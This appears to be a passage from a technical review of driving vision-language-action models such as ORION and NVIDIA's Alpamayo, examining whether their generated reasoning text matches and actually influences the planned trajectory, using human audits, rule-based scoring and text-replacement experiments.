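Separate planners are still common in driving models. NVIDIA's *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that a scene description can look like reasoning even when a separate planner or output module produced the action.

Some of these systems use language models to improve the planner during training. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, describes DriveVLM and Senna as "dual-system" designs that transfer knowledge from a vision-language model to a network that plans from camera input. *Alpamayo-R1* cites DiMA, which transfers such knowledge to planners that contain no language model.

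Language can influence the driving in such a system through the planner's learned weights. For example, a planner whose training included signals about pedestrians may brake earlier for them. But if the transfer happens only in training, a sentence that a language model generates during the drive does not reach the planner, so replacing "slow down for the pedestrian" with unrelated text would not change how the car drives.

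### Text first, then the trajectory

A driving VLA with a chain-of-thought gives the text a chance to matter during the drive. Write o for everything the model receives (camera images, recent motion and any text inputs, such as a route instruction), r for the rationale and a for the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues describe the process as drawing a rationale given the inputs, and then a trajectory given both the rationale and the inputs:

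p(r, a | o) = p(r | o) · p(a | r, o)

This equation is a basic rule of probability, so it holds for any pair of outputs, even when the text makes no difference to the trajectory and p(a | r, o) equals p(a | o). These models are distinct because they generate r first and make it available to the planner.

The o in the last factor gives the model a direct route from scene to trajectory, which lets it bypass its own text. Removing it would leave p(a | r), a planner whose only input is the text. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the text is "slow down for the pedestrian". If the car brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it covers about 43.5 metres in the next 6.4 seconds and is still moving. If it brakes at 2, it stops after 25 metres. Both trajectories fit the text, but if the crossing is 30 metres ahead, only the second stops before it. The planner needs the images or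 some other measurement of distance to choose between them.

Whether imitation training teaches the planner to use the text depends on how much information the labels add to the images. If a lane is blocked with equal room on both sides, and human drivers pass on the left half the time, the images leave one bit of uncertainty about the side. A label such as "nudge left" removes all of it. If a red light is clearly visible and 99% of drivers stop, the images already make stopping almost certain, so a label can remove only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty. Training can therefore gain much more from the text in the ambiguous scene, and the text's influence may be strongest there.

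A model may also bypass its generated reasoning by planning from its text inputs rather than from camera images. Manalu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without various kinds of information. Planning could remain strong without generated reasoning or images, but it got worse without the text inputs. Song and colleagues suggested that the reasoning was a by-product. Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models does not show whether any one of them uses the text it generates.

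### Words and actions in one sequence

AutoVLA has a particularly direct connection between text and trajectory. It is based on Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, and adds a set of action tokens to that model's vocabulary. Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and generates text, and each action token stands for a piece of vehicle motion. AutoVLA generates its reasoning and then its action tokens in a single sequence, so each action token can draw on the reasoning as well as on earlier action tokens.

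If a researcher changes "slow down" to "keep speed", the context of every action token changes. No separate module has to translate the sentence for the planner. But the image tokens are in the same context, and training determines how much weight the model gives to the text and to the images. The action tokens also depend on one another, so if the first few describe braking, the rest can continue the braking without using the sentence.

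*Alpamayo-R1* describes AutoVLA as switching adaptively between thinking and acting, so AutoVLA can also skip the reasoning. To do this, it must have learned to map the scene directly to a trajectory. It can also use this mapping when it generates a rationale, so the option to skip reasoning saves time but probably strengthens the bypass of the text.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, Waymo's EMMA also generates its explanation, a four-part driving rationale, before the waypoints that make up the trajectory. The waypoints can depend on the rationale for the same reason as in AutoVLA.

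### ORION's planning token

ORION, a driving VLA from 2025, gives its planner a list of numbers rather than text. One module first combines the images from several cameras over time. A language model then answers three rounds of questions about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. The model condenses the result into the list of numbers, called a planning token, which a separate generative planner uses to produce the trajectory.

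The text can affect the driving if it changes those numbers. For the zebra crossing, the answers might be "clear weather, two-lane road", "a pedestrian on the crossing" and "slow down". A useful planning token would carry the pedestrian's position and the need to brake. But the language model also receives the visual information, so the token could carry both even if the answers left them out.

The developers trained the three components jointly, so the planner's errors can shape the token. This training encourages the token to contain whatever helps the planner, but does not require it to preserve the meaning of the words. The planner might respond to an incidental property of the text, such as a word that was common in scenes with braking. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of this when shuffling the words of one inserted text barely changed its effect on the predicted path.

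### Alpamayo's trajectory decoder

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models separate language and trajectory differently. In the released Alpamayo-R1, an 8.2-billion-parameter backbone processes the images and generates the text, and a 2.3-billion-parameter decoder, called the action expert, produces the trajectory. These figures come from NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), which uses the model's later name.

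For each token it processes, the backbone stores two lists of numbers at every layer, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. Later computations use the keys to find relevant tokens and then read the corresponding values. Nguyen and colleagues describe the decoder as reading both the image features and the cache entries for the chain of thought.

The decoder thus receives the backbone's internal representation of the text. To test a replacement sentence, Nguyen and colleagues have to run the backbone over the new words and build new cache entries. The backbone can draw on the images when it processes the word "pedestrian", so the entry for that word may include the pedestrian's position and speed. Even a decoder that read only the text entries could therefore get visual information that the sentence leaves out. Finding that the decoder attends to the text would not prove that it uses the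 text's meaning.

The decoder generates a trajectory by flow matching. It starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards a plausible plan, guided by the backbone's representation. The plan has 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one for every tenth of a second. A formula for vehicle motion then converts the pairs into positions, starting from the car's current speed and heading. The text may help determine whether the car brakes or continues, but a sentence contains much less detail than the plan's 128 numbers.

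NVIDIA's descriptions of the step between text and trajectory differ slightly. In the design overview in *Alpamayo-R1*, the backbone also generates a coarse version of the trajectory as discrete tokens, which the action expert converts into a continuous path. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) does not mention coarse tokens and describes the action expert as generating trajectories from the backbone's representation once the text is complete. If the backbone generates those tokens first, the text may affect the trajectory at that step, before the action expert starts.

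NVIDIA presents the reasoning text as a way to make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable". This is possible because the decoder has access to the text, but the decoder also has access to the image features throughout.

### How NVIDIA trained the released Alpamayo models

Researchers test Alpamayo using weights published by NVIDIA, not all of which match the model in the original paper. *Alpamayo-R1* describes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates Chain of Causation examples, followed by reinforcement learning (RL). The RL stage is meant to improve the reasoning and its consistency with the trajectory, and the paper reports gains of 45% and 37% respectively.

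NVIDIA published the R1 weights in December 2025 and renamed the model Alpamayo 1 the following month. The code repository's documentation, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, states that the released model "has not undergone RL post-training". NVIDIA later released the code for that stage, but the repository still lists the resulting R1 weights as missing. The reported 37% gain in consistency therefore does not apply to the R1 model that outside researchers can download.

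Alpamayo 1.5 received RL post-training, according to NVIDIA's announcement, *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), and its catalogue entry, *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026). The announcement credits RL with particular improvements but does not name the rewards. Nguyen and colleagues state that RL was intended to make the reasoning and the action agree more closely.

| | Model in the R1 paper | Released Alpamayo-R1 | Released Alpamayo-1.5 |
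|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published | – | 3 December 2025 | 19 March 2026 |
| Backbone | Cosmos-Reason | Cosmos-Reason | Cosmos-Reason2 |
| Imitation of reasoning labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RL post-training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Navigation instructions as input | Optional | No | Yes |

The two released models differ in backbone and inputs as well as post-training, as the table shows, although Manalu and colleagues write that only the post-training differs. The training data may also differ. The R1 model card lists 700,000 reasoning labels, while NVIDIA's August 2026 overview lists three million for both models. Nguyen and colleagues state that Alpamayo-1.5 had more training data. Comparing these two models therefore cannot establish whether a stronger link between text and trajectory in Alpamayo-1.5 comes from RL.

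A user can give Alpamayo-1.5 a navigation instruction such as "turn left in 200m", and the model is designed to adjust its trajectory to follow it. Following the instruction does not show that the model's rationale influences its driving, because the instruction is an input, part of o in the factorisation, and can affect the rationale and the trajectory separately.

In August 2026, NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super, which has the same general design but a much larger backbone. NVIDIA describes all these models as teachers that run in the cloud, and suggests that developers use them to train smaller models for cars. A smaller model could copy the teacher's text and trajectories without learning any connection between them, so anyone who wants to rely on the text in a car would have to test the smaller model itself.

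### Explanations computed from a planner's search

Gyevnar and colleagues build an explanation system called XAVI on top of IGP2, an existing planner whose calculations people can inspect. As in Kim and colleagues' design, the text has no influence on the driving. XAVI calculates its explanations from the record of the planner's search, whereas Kim and colleagues' generator learned what to write from human annotators.

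IGP2 receives the positions and motion of nearby vehicles and estimates where each one is going. For instance, a car that pulls into the right lane and slows before a junction probably intends to turn right. IGP2 then simulates many possible plans, made up of actions such as continuing, changing lanes, taking an exit and stopping. It scores each simulation on factors such as travel time, comfort and collisions, and chooses the plan with the best expected score.

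XAVI turns the record of these simulations into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. If the search chose "change left" in 30 of the 40 simulations that passed through a certain state, the network gives that action a probability of 0.75 there. A passenger can then ask why the car changed lanes instead of going straight on. XAVI looks up the likely outcome of going straight and calculates how each part of the score would have differed:

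ΔR = E[R | actual plan] − E[R | alternative plan]

Here R is one part of the score, such as travel time, and E is its average over the relevant simulations. XAVI also estimates which vehicles mattered most by measuring how much the probabilities of the car's own actions depend on what each vehicle does. A fixed grammar turns the results into a sentence. In one test, the explanation was that going straight would probably have been slower, because the vehicle in front was likely to move right and then leave the road.

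An engineer can check every part of this sentence against a corresponding number. The method can also reveal outcomes missing from the original account of a scenario. For example, when Gyevnar and colleagues varied the starting positions, XAVI generated an explanation that going straight could have caused a collision.

This suggests that an explanation can be faithful without influencing the action. XAVI would fail Foutter and colleagues' mediation test, because overwriting its sentence would not change the car's path. But the sentence could still be an accurate account of why IGP2 chose that path. The mediation test suits a driving VLA that is supposed to reason in words, but it would be a poor test of a system that plans in some other way and explains its planning afterwards.

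A system with access to the planner can still produce incorrect sentences. In another scenario, the car needed to turn right, and XAVI was asked what would have happened if it had gone straight. XAVI answered that the car would not have reached its goal, and in some runs added that this was because another vehicle was likely to turn left. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that the other vehicle was not directly responsible. The car would have missed its goal because it was going the wrong way.

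They also point out that there is no formal proof that XAVI is faithful to IGP2. The network leaves out the individual time steps of the simulations and the way the search updates its estimates. It explains events only in terms of broad actions, so it gave the same cause for a slower journey as for a collision, although the other car's braking mattered more for the slower journey and its sudden lane change mattered more for the collision. The evaluation covered two simulated scenarios and included no passengers.

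XAVI's explanations are also limited in what they can cover, because IGP2 starts from a list of vehicles that another system has to supply. If that system mistook a picture for a car, XAVI could explain the resulting manoeuvre accurately but would have no information about the mistake. A driving VLA handles perception and planning together, so its text could in principle cover both. But it plans through calculations with learned weights, which leave no record of labelled alternatives and scores that XAVI could use to build an explanation.

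## Does the car's plan do what the text says?

The simplest check on a driving VLA is to compare the text it writes with the scene and the planned trajectory, without intervening on the model. This measures grounding and text-action consistency. Four studies from 2026 did this for Alpamayo models, and two also tested other driving VLAs. Their results differ widely, partly because they define agreement differently.

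### An audit by human readers

The most detailed human comparison is DriveAlignBench, a set of 150 texts and trajectories from Alpamayo-1.5. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected them for *Drive the Thoughts* by having the model drive in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, through 3D scenes reconstructed from real drives. At each planning step, the model output a short text and a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds.

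Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether the text could serve as a specification, meaning a statement of what the car should do that a checker could hold the trajectory against. A bad specification is useless for this purpose, so the annotators first judged each text without looking at the trajectory. They called a text reliable if it met three conditions:

- **Scene grounding.** Every fact that justifies the manoeuvre must be accurate and visible in the camera images. "Stop because the light is red" requires a visibly red light.
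- **Action safety.** The proposed manoeuvre must be safe in the actual scene. Overtaking into the path of an oncoming car fails.
- **Logical coherence.** The facts must plausibly justify the manoeuvre. If the stated aim is to yield to a merging vehicle, moving into that vehicle's lane does not follow.

Of the 150 texts, 100 met all three conditions. Among the 50 that failed, 43 had a grounding error, 7 proposed something unsafe and 6 were incoherent (6 texts had two of these faults). One text with a grounding error gave a vehicle directly ahead as the reason for keeping a distance, but that vehicle was in the next lane.

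Reliability depended heavily on the manoeuvre. It was 61 of 75 for lane keeping and 40 of 52 for following another vehicle, but only 16 of 42 for lane changes and 3 of 10 for speeding up to overtake. Yu and colleagues suggest the model does well when the relevant facts are directly visible and worse when it has to infer how lanes connect or whether a gap is free.

The annotators then compared each of the 100 reliable texts with its trajectory. They labelled a pair inconsistent if the trajectory contradicted the stated manoeuvre, left it out or departed materially from it, for example by slowing down when the text called for a complete stop. They found 26 inconsistent pairs. The model therefore produced both a reliable text and a trajectory that followed it in 74 of the original 150 pairs, just under half.

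The annotators also judged, separately from the text, whether each trajectory would create a hazard if the car followed it.

| Reliable texts only | Unsafe trajectories | Safe trajectories | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory follows the text (74) | 2 | 72 | 2.7% |
| Trajectory does not follow the text (26) | 7 | 19 | 26.9% |

Unsafe trajectories were about ten times as common where the text and trajectory disagreed as where they agreed. If safety and agreement were unrelated, a split at least this lopsided would occur in about one sample in a thousand. But the comparison includes only nine unsafe trajectories, and one person assigned most of the safety and agreement labels. That person may have been more likely to judge that a trajectory departed from the text if it looked alarming.

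A second annotator independently labelled ten pairs and agreed on all ten for consistency and safety, and on nine for reliability. Agreement was lower on a separate set of unsafe trajectories that Yu and colleagues picked from 117 hazardous or unusual scenes, at 13 of 19 reliability labels and 14 of 18 consistency labels.

After the annotators resolved their disagreements, 15 pairs remained in that set. In 5 of them, the unsafe trajectory did what the text described. A sensible instruction such as "change lanes to the left" doesn't specify when to move, so a trajectory can follow it and still be dangerous. Conversely, 19 of the 26 mismatches in the main sample were harmless.

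None of these figures is a rate for everyday driving, because Yu and colleagues selected mainly for variety. They chose scenes to cover 40 categories, then favoured simulator runs with types of decision or reason that their sample still lacked, and sampled at random only once they had stopped finding new ones. Lane changes appear in 42 of the 150 texts, far more often than a driver changes lanes in normal traffic. Because the lane-change texts were so unreliable, a sample of ordinary journeys would probably contain a higher share of reliable texts.

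### Scoring by keywords and thresholds

Mayumu and colleagues used fixed rules instead of human readers. They ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 clips of real driving, changing only the random seed. They then used keyword matching to search the 300 output texts for ten kinds of entity, such as a pedestrian or a vehicle ahead, and ten kinds of action.

A grounding test compared the entities mentioned in the text with automatic obstacle labels for the 282 outputs that had these labels. The average entity score was 35.3%. The text mentioned something absent from the scene in 25 cases (8.9%) and left out a relevant pedestrian in 94 (33.3%).

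The low score and the missed pedestrians depend on a broad definition of relevance. A pedestrian counts as relevant if she is within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and within 15 metres to either side. That includes someone walking along the pavement behind the car. NVIDIA's labelling rules for *Alpamayo-R1* require only the factors that influence the driving decision, so a model trained on those labels should leave her out, and each such omission lowers its score. The 35.3% therefore measures how completely the text describes the scene as well as how accurately.

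The 8.9% figure is a better guide to how often the model invents things, though it doesn't count subtler errors. Keyword matching can confirm that a vehicle is nearby, but Yu and colleagues' annotators also checked whether it was in the stated lane and moving as described. They found grounding errors in 43 of 150 texts (29%) from the later model.

Mayumu and colleagues also found that texts with higher overall scores came with more accurate trajectories. The average displacement error was 1.694 metres when the text scored at least 0.5 and 2.278 metres when it scored lower. A dark or crowded scene could make both the text and the trajectory worse, so this doesn't show that better text led to better driving.

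For text-action consistency, they report an average of 48.3%. The rates for individual manoeuvres are very uneven:

| Manoeuvre in the text | Share of trajectories counted as consistent |
|---|---|
| Keep lane | 100% |
| Nudge | 100% |
| Decelerate | 69.0% |
| Stop | 62.1% |

The overall average is lower than all four rates. Other manoeuvres, or texts in which the parser recognised no manoeuvre, must have lowered it, but the paper does not explain how. The paper also counts only 78 mismatches, about a quarter of the 300 outputs. The rates for individual manoeuvres are therefore easier to interpret than the average.

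Even these depend on the thresholds, such as the limit of 0.5 metres per second on the final speed after a stated stop. Suppose a car is moving at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour) and the light 80 metres ahead is red. Steady braking at about 1.2 metres per second squared would stop it at the line after 11.4 seconds. The model's trajectory ends after 6.4 seconds, when the car is still moving at about 6 metres per second. "Stop for the red light" accurately describes what the car is doing, but it fails under the rule.

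Some of the failed stops may be of this kind. Others are probably real, because Mayumu and colleagues report that in 50 of the 78 mismatches, the text described a stop or deceleration but the trajectory continued.

Some direct evidence suggests that fixed rules are a poor substitute for a human reader. As a baseline for their monitoring software, Yu and colleagues built a checker that matched phrases in the text to thresholds on the trajectory. It caught only 9 of the 26 pairs that people had labelled inconsistent and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 consistent ones. Mayumu and colleagues used different rules, which may work better, but they did not report a comparison with human labels.

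### Stated speed and planned speed in a simulator

In VLADriveBench, Nguyen and colleagues compared each model's text with its driving as the car approached a hazard. They ran ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 in the CARLA driving simulator, in scenarios that each contained one critical feature: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. Three general-purpose language models read each text and voted on what action it stated, whether it mentioned the critical feature, and whether it described anything that wasn't there. Their votes agreed almost perfectly with a human annotator's labels on 200 texts.

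Their alignment score covers only speed. It sorts the stated action and the car controller's target speed into accelerate, maintain or decelerate, then compares them. Because many phrases are ambiguous, either one can belong to two classes, and any overlap counts as agreement. At cruising speed, for example, "maintain speed" agrees with both holding speed and speeding up.

The table shows results for three kinds of scenario when the car was 10 to 20 metres from the hazard. All figures are percentages.

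| Scenario and measure | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane: mentioned | 25.4 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| Pedestrian in the car's lane: something invented | 59.8 | 19.9 | 17.7 |
| Pedestrian in the car's lane: speed agrees | 82 | 100 | 99 |
| Pedestrian crossing: mentioned | 97.8 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Pedestrian crossing: something invented | 55.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
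| Pedestrian crossing: speed agrees | 94 | 59 | 56 |
| Stopped car blocking the lane: mentioned | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stopped car blocking the lane: something invented | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Stopped car blocking the lane: speed agrees | 92 | 64 | 13 |

When a pedestrian was in the lane, ORION's text agreed with its planned speed 82% of the time but mentioned the pedestrian only about a quarter of the time. Most of the texts that agreed must therefore have left out the most important reason to slow down. Within 10 metres of a red light, only 54% of the texts that mentioned the light gave the right colour.

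Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern with the stopped car. Its text always mentioned the stopped car and invented nothing, but agreed with the planned speed only 13% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the Alpamayo models tend to brake early, so the car they are driving is already crawling well before it reaches the hazard, while the text still calls for slowing down. A passenger would probably see nothing wrong with the text.

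At speeds between 2 and 4 metres per second, ORION's action agreed with its text in 96.5% of cases when the text called for acceleration and 85.7% when it called for slowing. In the same speed range, the method classified the two Alpamayo models' actions as "maintain" in all but one of 4,542 measurements, whether the text called for acceleration or slowing.

The threshold may explain part of this apparently complete disconnect. At 3 metres per second, the method counts a clear change only if the target speed differs from the current speed by more than 0.3 metres per second. If the target is for a control step a tenth of a second ahead, a car braking at 2 metres per second squared changes speed by only 0.2 metres per second, and the method records "maintain". ORION and Alpamayo also ran with different controllers, so their target speeds may not be directly comparable.

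Nguyen and colleagues checked the texts by hand for self-contradictions and found them in 14.3% of 126 ORION texts and fewer than 0.2% of Alpamayo texts. One ORION text, generated on an empty road, described a stationary car directly ahead, then gave the absence of other vehicles as one reason to keep speed. ORION has more opportunity for such errors because it writes three answers at each step, while Alpamayo writes a single sentence.

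The setting also favoured ORION, which was trained on data from CARLA. The Alpamayo models learned from real camera images, so they may make more mistakes in the simulator than on real roads.

### Stated direction and planned direction

Manalu and colleagues ran a simpler test of steering. They used a language model to classify the direction in which each text committed the car to moving. For texts labelled left or right, they checked which side of the car's starting line the trajectory ended on. They excluded texts labelled "straight".

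| Model and dataset | Trajectory ends on the stated side | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% |

Both Alpamayo results are what one would expect if the stated direction were unrelated to the endpoint. Tossing a coin 155 times gives about 78 heads on average, and 71 is not unusual. Manalu and colleagues also compared the median endpoints of "left" and "right" trajectories, which were 7.06 metres apart for AutoVLA on DriveLM, 0.27 metres apart for Alpamayo-R1, and 0.01 metres apart for Alpamayo-1.5.

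The driving instruction AutoVLA receives could influence both its text and its trajectory, so its high rate does not necessarily mean that the trajectory follows the text. A gap of 7 metres also suggests that many of its texts described turns or lane changes, which are easy to detect from an endpoint. Manalu and colleagues' examples from Alpamayo-1.5 describe nudges, which are much smaller movements.

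### Two incompatible results for nudges

Mayumu and colleagues report that every nudge Alpamayo-R1 stated was consistent with its trajectory, while Manalu and colleagues find that the direction it states matches the trajectory no better than chance. Both used real driving clips from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The results most likely differ because of how each group scored them, and both scoring methods have problems.

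Mayumu and colleagues give explicit rules for stopping, decelerating and turning, but none for nudging or keeping lane. If their software treated any action without a rule as consistent, those two actions would automatically score 100%. If it instead applied the one-metre rule for turns, a perfect score for nudging would be surprising, because many nudges are smaller than a metre. They don't say which approach they used or how many nudges they tested.

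Mayumu and colleagues attribute the contrast between steering and braking to the trajectory decoder, which they say handles sideways shifts naturally but has no explicit mechanism for committing to a speed. This explanation is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's design, because half of the decoder's output values are accelerations.

Manalu and colleagues' rule is explicit, but it relies on the endpoint, which is a poor way to detect a nudge. *Alpamayo-R1* defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary offset within the lane, and an out-of-lane nudge as a brief crossing of the lane line followed by a return. If the car moves around a parked truck and returns to its original position in the lane within 6.4 seconds, the endpoint does not show the nudge.

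Bends in the road are a further problem, because the model gives positions relative to where the car is and which way it is pointing at the start. A car that simply follows a gentle bend moves sideways in these coordinates by approximately

y ≈ s² / (2R)

where s is the distance travelled and R is the radius of the bend. At 10 metres per second, the car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. A bend with a radius of 2 kilometres looks almost straight, but it moves the endpoint sideways by about 1 metre, enough to cancel a one-metre nudge. With a radius of 500 metres, the shift is about 4 metres. The car's starting angle matters too. If it points one degree away from the direction of the lane, the endpoint moves by another 1.1 metres.

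Yu and colleagues give a real example from Alpamayo-1.5. The text described a nudge to the left because a rubbish bin was sticking out into the lane. The lane bent to the right, so the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, and the endpoint rule would record a contradiction. Relative to the lane's centre, however, the car moved from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left, which matches the text.

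Road curvature could therefore outweigh a small sideways move and produce scores close to 50%. Suppose every nudge ends with the car half a metre to the stated side, and bends shift the endpoint by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 metres. A model that always did what it wrote would then pass the endpoint test only about 55% of the time. If the car had returned to its original line by the end, the model would pass 50% of the time.

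Two findings also suggest that the mismatch is partly real. Left and right bends should roughly cancel out in the medians, so lasting nudges should leave a visible gap between the "left" and "right" groups, but the gap for Alpamayo-1.5 was one centimetre. Manalu and colleagues show a case where editing the images changed the text from "nudge right" to "nudge left" while the trajectory stayed almost the same. A bend cannot explain this because the road was the same both times, although this is only one example.

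The papers do not settle the question. DriveAlignBench comes closest, because its annotators could watch the video and take the lane into account, but it covers only Alpamayo-1.5 and reports consistency for all manoeuvres together. A better test would separate nudges from turns and lane changes. For each trajectory, it would track the car's position relative to the lane centre and record the largest change from the starting position. Without such a test, neither the perfect score nor the chance-level score is good evidence about how Alpamayo-R1 nudges.

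### Agreement without influence

Even a perfect measure of agreement would leave the cause of the trajectory open. Suppose that a model's text generator and planner share no information except the camera images. Each correctly recognises whether the car needs to slow down in 95% of scenes, and their errors are independent. The text and trajectory will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

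0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of scenes. This is similar to many of ORION's scores, and in this example the text has no influence at all.

If the two parts use the same visual features, they also tend to make the same mistakes, which raises agreement further. A model that overlooks a pedestrian may write "the road is clear, keep speed" and plan to keep its speed, so the text and trajectory are consistent even though the car is about to hit the pedestrian. Yu and colleagues' grounding condition would catch this, but not the case that Foutter and colleagues warn about, in which the text is correct and consistent with the trajectory but has no effect on it.

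Nguyen and colleagues replaced ORION's text and concluded that its text and trajectory were highly aligned because each responded separately to the same images. Alpamayo-1.5 had lower alignment, but its trajectory did respond to the meaning of the replacement text. Neither high nor low alignment therefore shows whether the text affects the trajectory. For example, a sentence can make a car brake harder than it otherwise would, and the car can still fail a test that requires it to stop.

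## Does changing the text change the plan?

Two 2026 studies altered the text of several driving VLAs and reached apparently opposite conclusions about one model, Alpamayo-1.5. VLADriveBench, by Nguyen and colleagues, calls the model's text "strongly causal". Manalu and colleagues, who also tested three other models, concluded that the text is "weakly coupled" to the driving. The measurements disagree less than these descriptions suggest, because the studies used different scenes, replacement texts and metrics.

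### Replacing the text

In a text intervention, the researcher saves the model's own text, its trajectory and the random seed. The researcher then substitutes a different text, has the model generate a second trajectory with the seed and all other inputs unchanged, and measures the distance between the two trajectories. The seed stays the same because a new one could change Alpamayo's trajectory even with the same text.

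Nguyen and colleagues insert the new text differently for each model. For Alpamayo, they rebuild the stored keys and values by running the backbone over the replacement words one at a time. For ORION, they replace all three of its answers.

When Manalu and colleagues change the meaning of a model's text, they replace less of it in some models than in others. In ORION, they edit only the justification that follows the recommended action, so the edited text may still recommend keeping speed. In AutoVLA, they edit only the block that gives the reason for the action, and in the Alpamayo models, they edit the whole sentence.

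The two groups also measure the change differently. Nguyen and colleagues record the change in how far forward the planned path reaches after two or three seconds, so a negative value means the new text shortened the plan. Manalu and colleagues use average displacement error, but they compute it between two trajectories from the same model instead of between a model's trajectory and a human driver's. A high value means the text changed the plan, whether for better or worse.

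Average displacement error includes steering, which forward distance mostly misses, but it has no sign. If the new text calls for a stop and the car speeds up, the error is as large as if the car had slowed by the same amount. The metric can therefore show that the text influenced the plan, but not that the model followed the text.

### Two controls

To check whether the insertion procedure might disturb the model, Nguyen and colleagues insert the model's own original text, which should leave the trajectory unchanged. In both Alpamayo models, the stored keys and values were bit-for-bit identical and the trajectories did not differ. ORION's trajectories differed by less than 2 millimetres at three seconds, probably because of rounding on the graphics processor. Manalu and colleagues run the same check before their edits.

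A model may also react to new wording that means the same thing. Manalu and colleagues therefore have a language model paraphrase each original text, and they subtract the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = (distance moved after the edit) − (distance moved after the paraphrase)

If an edit that changes the meaning moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres on average and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect is the difference, 0.6 metres. The effect is negative when the paraphrase moves the trajectory further than the edit does.

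This subtraction can understate the influence of meaning, because it ignores the direction of each shift. Suppose the paraphrase shifts the path 0.3 metres to the left and the edit shifts it 0.3 metres to the right. The two paths are then 0.6 metres apart, but the calculated effect is zero.

Neither control detects an insertion that fails completely. If a software fault kept the old keys and values in place, re-inserting the original text would still reproduce the original trajectory, but so would inserting any other text. A researcher who finds no effect needs further evidence that the new words reached the planner, such as a text that does change the trajectory.

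### ORION reacts to the words but not to their meaning

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION on a straight, empty city road in the CARLA simulator, where the only traffic light was always green. They first wrote texts that should make the car brake, such as one mentioning a pedestrian in the lane, but none of them did. They then took a text that ORION had generated just before braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This text shortened the predicted path in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.437 metres at three seconds.

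This text mentions a stationary car 30 metres ahead, but recommends keeping speed and staying in the lane because there is no immediate obstacle. Shuffling its words into nonsense had almost the same effect, shortening the path by an average of 0.429 metres. A text made only of the word "depicts", which appears in all of ORION's texts on this road, shortened the path by 0.846 metres.

The table gives results from a larger set of runs on the same road. The middle column compares single plans made with the inserted text to those made with ORION's own text. The right column gives the average speed when the car drove with the inserted text throughout.

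| Text given to ORION | Change in planned distance at 3 s | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text, re-inserted | 0.000 m | 6.45 m/s |
| Text generated before braking | −0.426 m | 5.43 m/s |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.417 m | 5.41 m/s |
| Pedestrian in the lane, slow down and stop | +0.187 m | 8.17 m/s |
| Red light, slow down and stop | +0.220 m | 8.18 m/s |
| Car ahead, maintain speed | +0.217 m | 8.13 m/s |
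| No obstacles, accelerate | +0.172 m | 6.35 m/s |
| "depicts", 3 times per answer | +0.232 m | 8.18 m/s |
| "depicts", 150 times per answer | −3.716 m | 3.53 m/s |

The instruction to stop for a pedestrian made the car drive faster. That alone does not prove that ORION ignores meaning, because the pedestrian text is also about half as long as the one that caused braking, and the results for "depicts" show that length has a large effect. The shorter text could have increased the car's speed more than the word "stop" reduced it.

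The pedestrian and car texts allow a better comparison. Both begin with the same description of a city street, but one ends with a decision to stop and the other with a decision to maintain speed. The resulting plans differ by only 3 centimetres on the city road and 1 millimetre on a suburban road. These texts also differ in length, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it gives little sign that the stated decision affects the plan. Consistent with this, Nguyen and colleagues also found that at many steps, changing the scene description removed the braking effect of ORION's own text, while changing the objects or the decision did not.

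These experiments took place in the simulator that supplied ORION's training data, so unfamiliar images don't explain the result. Manalu and colleagues reached the same conclusion using real recordings. When they rewrote ORION's justification to support a different manoeuvre, the trajectory changed no more than it did when they paraphrased the justification. Their edit may have left the recommended action in place, which would make this result weaker evidence by itself, but Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the recommendation.

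### Alpamayo-1.5 brakes for a car that is not there

Nguyen and colleagues gave Alpamayo-1.5 short sentences in the style of its own text on the same city road, which was empty each time. One was an instruction to stop for a stationary car blocking the lane, another to stop for a pedestrian, and a third to accelerate because the road was clear.

Each text changed the trajectory in the direction it called for. After two seconds, the planned path was 0.391 metres shorter with the invented car, 0.346 metres shorter with the invented pedestrian and 0.083 metres longer with the instruction to accelerate. On the suburban road, the braking texts had similar effects and the accelerating text had a larger one, of 0.233 metres.

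These figures come from open-loop tests. In closed-loop driving, the effect builds up:

| Text inserted throughout the drive | After 2 s | After 4 s | After 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own text | 0.0 m | −0.2 m | −0.6 m |
| Accelerate, road is clear | 0.0 m | 0.0 m | +0.2 m |
| Stop for the pedestrian | −1.6 m | −7.7 m | −14.9 m |
| Stop for the car | −2.1 m | −10.2 m | −20.1 m |

When its text included the invented car, Alpamayo-1.5 covered 20.1 metres (about a third of the route) less than normal in 5.9 seconds. The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance.

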